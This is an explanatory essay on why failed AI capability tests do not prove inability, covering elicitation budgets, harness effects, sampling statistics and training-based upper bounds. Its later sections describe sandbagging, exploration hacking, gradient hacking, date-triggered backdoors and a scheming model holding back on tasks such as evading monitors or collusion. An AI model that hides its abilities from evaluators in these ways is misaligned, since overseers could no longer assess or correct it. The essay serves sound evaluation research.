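# Upper bounds on what an AI model can do

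## Why a failed test does not show that a model is unable

An upper bound on an AI model is a claim that its performance on some task will not exceed a certain level, given stated methods and resources. A lower bound is a level the model has already reached. The strictest upper bound is a claim of inability, meaning that the model cannot do the task to the required standard, whatever anyone tries within a stated budget. Developers rely on such claims when they decide to release a model. They often justify the release with a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, safety cases often rest on the premise that a model probably cannot do harm with a dangerous ability it did not show in testing.

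In a capability evaluation, evaluators give a model tasks and score the results. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed once people start using it. A prompt is the text that a user or program feeds into the model. A scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, which changes its weights. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training reinforces the ones that score better. Elicitation is everything people do, through prompts, scaffolds or fine-tuning, to get a model to perform as well as it can on a task.

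Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that if the question is what the bare model can do, a prompt, a scaffold or a tool's output is just another input, whereas fine-tuning produces a different model. Safety decisions usually still have to account for fine-tuning, because anyone who has the weights can do it.

Now write $M$ for the weights, $T$ for a task and $E$ for the set of all the ways of eliciting the task from the model. The two claims then have different logical forms:

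$$\text{ability: } \exists\, e \in E \text{ such that } M \text{ succeeds at } T \text{ under } e$$

$$\text{inability: } \forall\, e \in E,\; M \text{ fails at } T \text{ under } e$$

A single success settles the upper line because it exhibits an $e$ that works, and later failures don't change that. Failures do not settle the lower line, because each one rules out only one member of $E$, which contains every prompt anyone could write, every combination of tools and every set of training examples. A usable claim has to restrict $E$ to what somebody could try within a budget, but even that smaller set is far too large to search. Mahran calls this point a commonplace of the field, and few people dispute it in this form. People do disagree about how strong the evidence from a long run of failures is, given that it isn't proof.

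### Same weights, different score

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) presents Meta's second suite of security tests for language models. Some tasks involved buffer overflows, a classic flaw in which a program copies more input into a region of memory than the region can hold, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Each task was a short C program, generated at random so that no model could have memorised it. The model had to find an input that overflowed the buffer and set a neighbouring variable to a value in a narrow range. Changing the variable at all earned half a mark, and hitting the range earned a full mark. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05. From the full set of exploitation tests, Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

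Two months later Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, went back to how the tests posed the problem. The model received an entire source file and had to reply with a single string. It had no room to reason and no means of running the program. Human researchers do not find vulnerabilities that way, so Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold, Project Naptime, modelled on how they do. It contained a code browser, a Python interpreter for the arithmetic, a debugger in which the model could try an input and watch what happened, and an automatic check on whether the attack had worked. Each attempt could run to 16 steps. They also reran the original prompt as a control, and counted the best result over one, ten and twenty attempts. For GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer-overflow tasks the scores were these:

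| Attempts allowed | Original prompt, rerun | Naptime scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Barnett and Thiergart report that the share of vulnerabilities exploited rose from 5% to 71% and then 100%. These figures are actually average scores, and the contrast is sharper once they are read that way. Every point in the reruns of the original prompt came from half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off near 0.50 however many times anyone repeated it. The original prompt also never mentioned that there was a memory flaw to exploit. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence about the flaw, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, raised its score over twenty attempts inside Naptime from 0.26 to 0.72.

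Successes need checking too, because a success shows only that the model can do the task as it was built, which may be easier than it was meant to be. In a harder group of tasks, Glazunov and Brand found that some of the generated programs could be crashed in an easy way that nobody had intended. After they fixed this, GPT-4 Turbo's best score under Naptime dropped from 0.76 to 0.55.

A recent model's score can still depend heavily on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, scored by how efficiently a player gets through them compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes,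 and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Those two scores came from different reasoning settings, but with both set to "high" the figures are 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, well above its best score with the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already described the mechanism in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to two features of the standard software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. As a result, Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. Changing both settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3%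 to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the larger number, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra point the same way. Press coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with a 7.8% for Sol, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as an even footing for comparing models, and it is a sensible choice for that purpose. But the lower score does not help bound what Astra can do. Even the higher score is only the better result from the two harnesses compared here, and a different harness might raise it.

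### From sixty failures to "it cannot"

Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all 60 of its attempts. It might still be able to do the corresponding harm, because it might succeed if given more attempts, the evaluators might not have elicited its full ability, and the test task is only a proxy for the real one.

Sampling is the gap that statistics can measure. A model's output varies from attempt to attempt, so an unbroken run of failures may be bad luck. If the true success rate per attempt is $p$, the chance of 60 independent failures is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting that to 5% and solving gives

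$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

so with 95% confidence the success rate is below about 5%. Medical researchers use the same formula when no patient in a small trial suffers a given side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out; the shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials. Five per cent is a weak guarantee for a task that needs to succeed only once. A model with a true success rate of 1% would get through this 60-attempt test without a single success 55% of the time, and a user who made 300 attempts would then have about a 95% chance of at least one success. To bring the bound itself down to 1%, evaluators need 299 clean attempts.

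Running more attempts narrows the gap between failing a test and being unable, and the number of attempts needed is predictable, but this holds only for the prompt and scaffold in use. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate measured by a test for harmful outputs depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling protocol as well as the model, so changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

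Repeating a test does not close the elicitation gap. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20 in twenty attempts with the original CyberSecEval prompt and 0.71 in one attempt inside Naptime. A confidence interval based only on the first result could have been narrow, but it would have estimated the model's performance with that prompt, not what the model can do. Kaur makes the point using the odds between two hypotheses, that the model can produce the output under some procedure and that it cannot under any. If even a capable model would rarely succeed under the procedure used, a record of only failures is almost equally likely under both hypotheses, so it barely changes the odds.

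The strength of the evidence from a failed test depends on how much more often the procedure would succeed against a dangerous model than against an acceptable one. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a red-teaming campaign would succeed 90% of the time against the dangerous model and 10% against the acceptable one, a single failure is as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts on a fixed benchmark used to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that. A failure after skilled, well-aimed effort is therefore real evidence. But the evaluator needs to know the success rate against a dangerous model, and nobody has measured that rate for a new model on a task no model has yet done.

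A provider's evaluation shows what a model can do with the provider's own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) notes that a third party with a better scaffold or more computing power can get better results. The difference can be large. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found that on some agentic tasks (tasks in which a model acts over many steps), changes in elicitation affected results much more than changes of model version did.

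The proxy gap would remain even if evaluators closed the other two. Nobody can ethically test whether a model will help carry out a real attack, so evaluators use a proxy task, a safe and measurable stand-in. Failing the proxy shows that a model cannot help cause the harm only if anyone who could cause the harm with the model could also get the model to pass the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this always holds, because the proxy may be too narrow and an open setting may allow approaches that evaluators never tested. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds that tests may underestimate a model because an automated agent may stop at a policy refusal, a CAPTCHA or a broken server, none of which is related to the ability being tested. A person could clear these obstacles by hand in a few runs but not in hundreds.

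Proxy tests can also overstate a model's ability. After bringing GPT-4 Turbo to a perfect score, Glazunov and Brand warned that a puzzle that always contains a bug is very different from real security research, where much of the work is finding the right place to look. They thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect a professional's daily work. The cautious 2024 verdict on cyber risk may therefore have been about right at the time, even though it relied on a test score that was badly wrong.

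### Evaluators who fall short and models that hold back

In the failures described so far, the evaluators did not find the method that works. A model can also fail because it is sandbagging, which means performing worse in a test than it is able to, whether by its own strategy or because somebody trained it to. A score of 0 in 60 could result from either cause, but the remedies differ. Better prompts and tools help against weak elicitation, but a model that recognises the test and aims for a low score may answer those prompts poorly too.

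Researchers have deliberately trained models to underperform. Mahran cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in which fine-tuned models approximately reproduced the ability profile of a weaker model. He also proves that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot tell an exact imitation of a weaker model from the weaker model itself. The proof assumes that the stronger model can compute the imitation, a further ability that his theory does not cover, so it does not show that any existing system could do this. It still implies that a safety case arguing for inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperated with the test. Few of the usual test results bear on that assumption.

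### Barnett and Thiergart's thesis

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue more generally that evaluations based on observing behaviour, however thorough, cannot establish upper bounds on a model's ability. Their main premise is that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached its optimum. Further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could always turn a failure into a success, and Naptime is their leading example of this.

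Another argument comes from in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its prompt without any change to its weights. Evaluators often break a dangerous task into component skills and test each one. If a model is competent at some components and fails others, it is hard to predict from the scores whether it could learn the missing skills during the task, from a manual or from its own earlier mistakes. Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that a model that narrowly fails every component would look safe in the test results but might still reach the required level this way.

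This argument applies most strongly to tests of a task's separate components. An end-to-end evaluation, with the documents and time a real user would have, would already reflect whatever the model learned during the task. But the choice of documents and the length of the run then become part of the elicitation, and the evaluator must again ask whether a better choice existed.

If "cannot establish" means only that a failed test does not prove inability, the thesis follows from the logic of the two formulas. Barnett and Thiergart mean something stronger, that a failure to elicit an ability is not on its own strong evidence that the model lacks it. Kaur's arithmetic counts against this as a general rule, because a failure can be considerable evidence when the procedure would probably have worked on a capable model. Training the model directly on the task is the best-known attempt to build such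 a procedure.

Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception for misuse by people, where what matters is how much an attacker could get out of the model. If evaluators are better than any attacker at eliciting a model's abilities, their failure is evidence that attackers would fail too. Evaluators can have advantages, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune, but an attacker who stole the weights could obtain the same. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could in principle outdo amateurs but doubt that they could outdo states, and judged in 2024 that actual evaluations fell short of this standard. The exception does not cover a misaligned AI system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had managed to elicit.

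## What a claim of inability has to specify

A claim that a model cannot do something becomes testable once it states who may try, with what resources, and what would count as success. The elicitation budget, $B$, is the money, data, skill, computing and time that the claim assumes someone may spend on getting the ability out of the model. Write $E_B$ for the set of elicitation methods that fit within $B$, and $s(M,T,e)$ for the score that the weights $M$ reach on task $T$ under method $e$. The model's ability at that budget is its best score over all those methods:

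$$A_B(M,T) = \max_{e \in E_B} s(M,T,e)$$

An inability claim puts this score below a threshold $\tau$:

$$A_B(M,T) < \tau$$

Evaluators observe $s$ only for the methods they tried, so their best result is a lower bound on $A_B$. Every method available on a small budget is also available on a larger one, so $A_B$ never falls as the budget grows. A claim of inability that holds against an attacker with a million dollars therefore also holds against one with ten thousand dollars and no other advantage, but the reverse does not follow.

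A complete claim might read: "Five skilled engineers with these weights, 100,000 dollars, six months and every method published by October 2026 cannot make the model complete this intrusion exercise in more than 1% of attempts." If any of those parts were missing, two people could disagree about whether a later success refuted the claim.

### What counts as success

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) set out what they take to be practitioners' working definition: a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of sampling outputs, in which it reliably succeeds. The definition requires reliable success to exclude cases like UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every word fragment at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text at all, including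 a working exploit, but nobody would say it can write one. The score in the formula therefore has to be a success rate, and the threshold has to be above zero.

The right threshold depends on how many attempts the budget allows, because even a rare success becomes likely over enough attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if the model's success rate per attempt exceeds a threshold, typically between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a user who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Making that many attempts is practical if a program can check each one, as with an exploit that either works or doesn't, but impractical if each check takes a week in a laboratory.

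Researchers often use a looser standard. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a task as effectively impossible for the model if none of 128 samples is correct, although the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 3/128, or 2.3%. At that rate, a user with 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Harding and Sharadin think that even reliable success is not enough for an ability, because a model can succeed by coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct reply is no evidence that it can add. They propose that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and they translate this condition into machine learning terms. Such coincidences matter less for an upper bound. If an evaluator mistakes a coincidental success for an ability, the bound is too cautious, which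 costs money but doesn't let a dangerous model through.

### Why the budget cannot be left out

Enough fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, so with unlimited further training somebody could turn $M$ into any other model with the same architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections). $A_B$ would then be the same for a trained model as for a network with random weights, since both could become the best model that the architecture permits. So "the model cannot do this, whatever anyone tries" is false for every task that some model with that architecture could learn.

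People who claim that a model can't do something usually have some limit on training in mind. But if they don't state that limit, they can dismiss any later success by saying that the team trained the model too much. The claim is then empty because no result could refute it.

A budget alone doesn't determine how well a model can be made to perform. Suppose one team spends 1,000 dollars on fine-tuning and the model reaches a 50% success rate. Another team spends a million dollars with a bigger dataset and gets 95%. A third spends only 1,000 dollars, on better examples, and also gets 95%. An expert might instead read the model's failed attempts, work out where it goes wrong and write a page of guidelines for the prompt, after which the model succeeds with no training. The first team's result supports a claim of inability only for people with similar data and skill.

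An evaluator also cannot safely conclude that a model is unable to do a task because a model that is stronger overall failed at it. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) gives a formal account in which one model can be at least as good as another when resources are ignored, but worse at a fixed budget. The account shows that such reversals are mathematically possible but does not measure how often they occur. A comparison between two models therefore needs a stated budget, just as a claim of inability does.

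### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Eliciting an ability brings out something the model already had, while teaching it puts something new into the weights. Both can take a model from failure to success, and before training, a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical. The difference matters because anyone who finds the right method may be able to bring out a hidden ability with little effort, whereas a missing one takes more data and work.

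Under one proposed definition, a model "can" do X if it would start doing X after fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations, at most about 1,000. The set need not exist, but it must be one that competent people who know the task could have written without tuning it to this particular model. The definition therefore covers tasks that evaluators can check but don't know how to perform, such as breaking into a computer that none of them can break into. In practice, an evaluator who wants to find out whether a model can do X might spend far more than the definition allows, perhaps 1% of the cost of the original training run. If the evaluator used the same small dataset both to define the ability and to look for it, the statement "fine-tuning brings out whatever the model can do" would be true by definition.

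The reason for counting examples is that a model which already has the skill needs very little information to start using it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, make this precise. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each correct answer before training on it, and its loss $\ell$ measures how surprising the answer was, in bits. After training, the average loss on fresh examples, $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$, measures the surprise that remains. The excess description length is the total difference over the $n$ training examples:

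$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ is the weights just before example $i$, and $\theta^*$ is the final weights. If the answers are random, nothing the model learns carries over to new examples, and the sum is about zero however long the training lasts. If the model has the skill and lacks only a cue, the surprise disappears after a few examples and the sum stays small. If the model has to learn a new skill, the surprise continues until it has seen every part of the skill, and the information gained per example can rise before it falls.

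Donoway and colleagues found that training only a few of a model's parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) works as well as training all of them until the information absorbed per trained parameter passes a limit. In models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, that limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicited skills and more than one bit for taught ones. The team has no theory for these values, and the measure depends on the training algorithm and so far covers only supervised fine-tuning.

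*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands can close 95% of it. A hundred 32-bit parameters take up only 400 bytes, which seems too little to hold a newly learned skill. The training more likely redirects the model towards something it could already do.

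A related test compares how readily a model learns different behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, studied an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An earlier search had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it rage at the user or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behaviour, updating 5% of a small set of added weights. The model reached 64% of the fully trained score for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviours. When they trained all the added weights, the difference disappeared because the model could then learn any of the three.

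This result is about tendencies, because the models could already produce all the behaviours and differed in how often they did. It therefore supports a test of ability only by analogy. The method can also miss a behaviour that a model already has, because slow learning does not prove that the behaviour is absent. Kane and colleagues had built one model with a hidden habit of leaving tasks unfinished, but when they trained 5% of its parameters, it still struggled to learn the habit from examples. They suspect the format was the cause, because this habit showed up in work on lists and the other habits showed up in ordinary prose.

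### Trying the definition on four cases

If a skill appears after 10 examples, the small-dataset definition counts the model as able, and this is usually right. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. One example shows the model which kind of reply the user wants, and the model already knew the arithmetic. But a few examples can also teach a very simple skill that the model lacked. A developer could probably train even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to misbehave whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. The definition would then count GPT-2 as able to hide bad behaviour behind a trigger, although nothing suggests that it would come up with the scheme on its own.

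The 1,000-example limit also allows some teaching of more complicated skills. Donoway and colleagues describe a simplified task made up of separate concepts, each of which must appear at least once in the model's training examples. Covering $n$ concepts takes about $n \log n$ random examples, and by the exact formula 1,000 examples are enough, on average, to cover about 175. A model that began with none of those concepts would still be counted as having had the ability all along.

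If the skill appears only after training on 100,000 examples, the definition counts the model as unable. That is sensible for a person using the model through a chat window. It may be false for a well-funded group that has the weights, because the group might be able to generate 100,000 examples with another model. The number of examples needed can also change. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, cut the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100. After one such round of training, we can infer little about the new weights from a claim about the old ones.

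A definition that mentions only fine-tuning doesn't settle whether a model is able when the skill appears only with a manual in the prompt. The budget settles it, because if the people the claim covers could get the manual, then prompting with it belongs in $E_B$ and the model is able. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data doesn't establish inability either, since a model can regain some of the missing ability from its prompt. It makes sense to report the score with and without the help. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for tasks that depend on earlier steps, measuring how a model performs unaided, with correct results for those steps, and with false ones. The manual should explain the method without containing the finished answer, because otherwise the test is the same as the one about 57.

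The hardest case is a skill that appears only with help from a stronger model. If the stronger model wrote training examples or a guide, the budget should allow for them as it would for any other dataset or manual. If the stronger model takes part in the task itself, the evaluator should also test it alone. If it does equally well alone, the success is evidence about the stronger model, but if only the pair succeeds, the claim has to be about the pair. Harding and Sharadin suggest something similar for very complex scaffolds, which they would treat as producing a new model. As AI systems become better than unaided people at eliciting abilities from other systems, a budget limited to what people can do by hand will describe fewer and fewer attackers.

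### Whose efforts the budget covers

Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could do with a model, which is the misuse case that Barnett and Thiergart treat as an exception. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, stands in for those people. A hundred full-time contractors would probably be an adequate substitute for a lone terrorist. Harding and Sharadin point out that what a person can do with a model can differ from what the model can do alone, since inexperienced programmers might be able to use a model to make malware that it could not make by itself.

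Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what a model might do in deployment, when some input brings out behaviour that testing did not. For example, a coding assistant might start inserting security holes into a company's software without anyone trying to make it do so. The evaluator has to build a version of the model that behaves at least as badly as the deployed one might, and measure that version. Harding and Sharadin's condition, that the model would succeed if it tried, comes close to what this evaluator needs to know.

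The distinction between eliciting and teaching matters much more for estimating what a model would do by itself than for estimating what people could do with it. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model to evade safety tests when it sees a date, and the model learns to do so. This shows that an attacker with the weights could do the same, which is relevant to a human-bounding estimate whether the skill was old or new, provided the training fits the attacker's budget. It shows almost nothing about whether the original model would evade tests by itself, because GPT-2 would probably learn the behavior too. To estimate that, the evaluator has to train the model enough to bring out the skills it already has, or the estimate will be too low, but not so much that the training adds new skills, which would make any model look dangerous.

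Both kinds of estimate are much easier for a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. Real deployments change as people publish better prompts and scaffolds, all of which a lone attacker can use. As long as nobody steals the weights, a developer that keeps them on its own servers can treat the deployment as a series of stationary periods and repeat the tests in each, giving its red team the latest published methods. If the results get worse, it can restrict the model or withdraw it.

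Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still repeat its tests but can no longer act on the results. To rule out an ability, the red team would have to anticipate everyone who will ever work on the model, including people using methods that nobody has invented yet. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have in numerous cases elicited abilities nobody had seen in a model, sometimes long after its release. Someone in 2033 might take a model from 2023, spend no more on data and computing than its first testers did, and elicit an ability they missed. A claim of inability about released weights therefore has to include either a date or a forecast of future methods.

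A weights-level claim is meant to hold however anyone deploys, prompts or modifies the trained model within the budget. A claim about one deployment covers a narrower set of methods, usually without fine-tuning, and often with filters, monitoring and a fixed scaffold in place. Many products also include instructions and tools that the user can't see, so an outside tester who fails to get a harmful answer has tested the whole product. The model may have been able to give the answer but refused, or a filter may have caught it.

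A claim that a model's weights lack a capability also covers any deployment whose methods fall within the budget the claim specifies. A claim about a deployment doesn't extend to the weights, but it can be more useful because it is easier to support and the developer controls most of what it depends on. The developer has to reassess it whenever the software around the model changes, as GPT-5.6 Sol's jump on ARC-AGI-3 shows.

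### Strict guarantees and probabilistic bounds

Taken literally, the formula is a strict guarantee that $A_B(M,T)$ is below the threshold for every method in the budget. Testing can't provide this guarantee for large language models. If the budget includes future methods, a guarantee would need a theory of these systems complete enough to show that even techniques nobody has thought of would fall below the threshold.

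A probabilistic bound states how confident the evaluator is, given the evidence:

$$P\big(A_B(M,T) < \tau \mid \text{evidence}\big) \geq 0.95$$

Evaluators forecast a range for what the model could do, for instance what a motivated group with a million dollars could get out of it four years from now, and check whether the 95th percentile of that forecast stays below the threshold. If it doesn't, the developer treats the model as though it had the ability. The forecast might start from what the evaluators got out of the model with a known amount of money and staff time, then estimate the gain from ten or a hundred times as much. Evaluators can compare earlier forecasts with what happened later, and widen the range if the earlier ranges were too narrow.

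The confidence level in a claim of inability has to cover uncertainty about the best method possible within the whole budget, unlike the 95% in the calculation for sixty failed attempts. Most of that uncertainty comes from methods the evaluators never tried.

The evaluator's testing budget also limits the confidence. Kaur defines an evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between an acceptable risk and an elevated one. The test's design and resources fix this ceiling, and rescoring or aggregating the results cannot raise it. If a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is elevated and 1 in 2,000 is acceptable, a thousand attempts without a harmful output shift the odds by a factor of about 1.65. That moves an evaluator from 50% confidence in the lower rate to 62%. Reaching 95% would take about 5,900 attempts, all without a harmful output.

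A well-founded claim made with 95% confidence still has a 5% chance of being false. A developer that made 20 independent claims at exactly that confidence, across several models and dangers, would have a 64% chance of being wrong about at least one. For a harm that must not happen even once, the threshold has to be set at a higher percentile, where the forecast depends most on guesses about methods that nobody has tried.

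## Training on the target task as an upper bound: the argument and its premises

If evaluators knew of one method that did at least as well as all the others, they could stop searching for better prompts and scaffolds. The main candidate is training the model on the dangerous task itself.

Suppose evaluators want to know how much a model knows about making biological weapons. In an example that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gives in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), they write multiple-choice questions on the subject and divide them at random into two sets. They fine-tune the model on one set, with the correct answers, and then test it on the other. The argument for treating its score as an upper bound goes like this:

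1. The training questions and the test questions come from the same distribution, because chance alone decided which question went where.
2. Fine-tuning favours correct answers, so it works against whatever makes the model answer worse than it could, such as a confusing format, a habit of refusing or a deliberate effort to fail.
3. The fine-tuned model therefore scores at least as high on the test questions as the original model would with any prompt or scaffold.
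4. If the fine-tuned model scores below the dangerous level, so would the original.

Write $M'$ for the model after fine-tuning. The third step then amounts to this:

$$s(M,T,e) \le s(M',T) + \epsilon \quad \text{for every } e \in E_B \text{ that leaves the weights unchanged}$$

The margin $\epsilon$ allows for training that brings out nearly all of what the model can do. The inequality does not cover an attacker who has the weights and can train the model for longer, or on better data, than the evaluators did. Against that attacker, the claim still depends on how the attacker's training resources compare with the evaluators'.

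*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing the inequality directly. The team took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in which further training had suppressed knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and two fine-tuning attacks. The better of the two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, supplied another prompt attack that most of the team could not see, and it brought out more than fine-tuning did on five models. The fine-tuning runs took at most 16 steps on 128 examples and used biology papers, not quiz questions, so training on the task itself might have closed the gap. All 65 models derive from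 the same original, and larger models may behave differently.

Developers seldom report adversarial fine-tuning tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only known open-weight frontier model for which anyone has reported running such tests before release.

### What each kind of test takes for granted

Hubinger ranks tests by what evaluators must assume to trust a low score. He is concerned with a model that may try to hide what it can do.

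| Test | What the evaluators must supply | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Test questions | The model is not gaming the test |
| Reinforcement learning, then testing | A way to score attempts | No exploration hacking |
| Supervised fine-tuning on identically distributed data, then testing | Correct answers | No gradient hacking |

In a prompting test, nothing penalises a wrong answer, so a model that recognises the test can deliberately answer wrongly. Hubinger expects capable models to recognise tests, because it is often easier to tell that a situation is staged than to stage it convincingly.

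Reinforcement learning improves on this, because a model that fails on purpose earns a lower reward, and training should correct that. It also requires only a way to score attempts, so evaluators can use it on tasks they could not do themselves. Hubinger gives the example of training a model, in a closed environment, to set up rented cloud computers for training other models. But training can reinforce only what the model does at least occasionally. In exploration hacking, a model avoids successful attempts during reinforcement learning so that there is nothing to reinforce. Under the definition in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), the model almost never makes the kind of attempt the developer hopes to reinforce on some of the training tasks, even though it is able to. That ability could show up as success on a reworded prompt or after a small change to the model's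 weights.

The arithmetic of training explains why this is effective. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each task, and the size of the update for attempt $i$ depends on how its reward $R_i$ compares with the average for the group:

$$\hat{A}_i \propto R_i - \bar{R}$$

If every attempt fails equally, all attempts get the same reward, and the rewards give the training no direction. A model that succeeds by accident once in 1,000 attempts will produce about 100 successes in a run of 100,000, and training can build on those. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts has about a 10% chance of producing even one. The second model's score stays flat, and evaluators would see the same result from a model that had no idea how to do the task.

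Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* says exploration hacking would be easy only if the model already knows what would succeed, and success looks different enough from failure that the model won't stumble into it. Where near misses earn partial reward, training can lead the model towards the full solution step by step. Hubinger's remedy is to start with supervised fine-tuning on whatever examples people can produce, then use reinforcement learning to go further. A model that wanted to hide an ability would have to guess which tasks people can demonstrate and fail only on the others. That guess is sometimes easy, and the remedy fails for those tasks.

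Supervised fine-tuning on identically distributed data involves no exploration, since the evaluators chose the examples beforehand. A model could defeat it only by gradient hacking, which means influencing how training changes its own weights. Jang and colleagues distinguish this from exploration hacking, in which the model manipulates the data rather than the effect of the training itself. Hubinger thinks gradient hacking is so difficult that evaluators can probably trust this kind of test until models are "well into the superhuman capability regime".

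If he is right, a failed test of this kind comes close to showing inability, at least where correct answers exist. But gradient hacking may not be the most likely way for the test to go wrong. A trained score bounds the ability of a model that holds back only if three conditions are met, and each can fail for quite ordinary reasons. First, if the model holds back on the test set, it must also hold back on the training set. Second, the training signal must penalize it for doing so. Third, the penalty must remove the behaviour.

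### Holding back in the test but not in training

A random split makes the training and test sets alike on average, and with enough questions the two are unlikely to differ much. If a model holds back on ten of 1,000 questions, and a random half of the 1,000 are used for training, the chance that all ten land in the test set is less than one in 1,000.

Tests of dangerous abilities rarely consist of 1,000 similar questions. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each for a different skill, such as evading a monitor or colluding with another copy of the model, and puts five in the training set and five in the test set. A scheming model would have a particular reason to hide its skill at collusion, so suppose it holds back only on that task. There is an even chance that the collusion task is in the test set, in which case the training has done nothing to stop the model from holding back on it. Dividing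 the tasks again doesn't help, because the developer can't train the model on the collusion task and also use that same task as a held-out test. The developer needs enough variations on the collusion task to fill both sets.

Even if the data are identically distributed, that may prove little. When there are few tasks, the developer has to consider directly whether the model would have held back on anything it was trained on.

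Evaluators sometimes train a model on related tasks and test it on the target, because training on the target behaviour itself may teach the model that behaviour. For example, even GPT-2 can be trained to misbehave when it sees a particular date. With this approach, though, a model could perform fully on the related tasks and hold back only on the target.

Long answers create an unintended difference between supervised fine-tuning and the test, even when the questions are perfectly matched. In fine-tuning, the model predicts each word after text that somebody else wrote, but in the test each word follows the model's own text. A model that can tell its own writing from other people's can in principle behave differently in the two situations. Evaluators can make this harder by splicing human corrections into the model's own text at irregular points, or they can watch for a model that predicts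 good answers much better than it writes them. Multiple-choice answers avoid the problem because they are a single letter, so the argument is stronger for quizzes than for long tasks such as breaking into a network.

### Demonstrations that are worse than the model

Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model for departing from the examples. This is the same as penalizing underperformance only if the examples are at least as good as the best the model could do.

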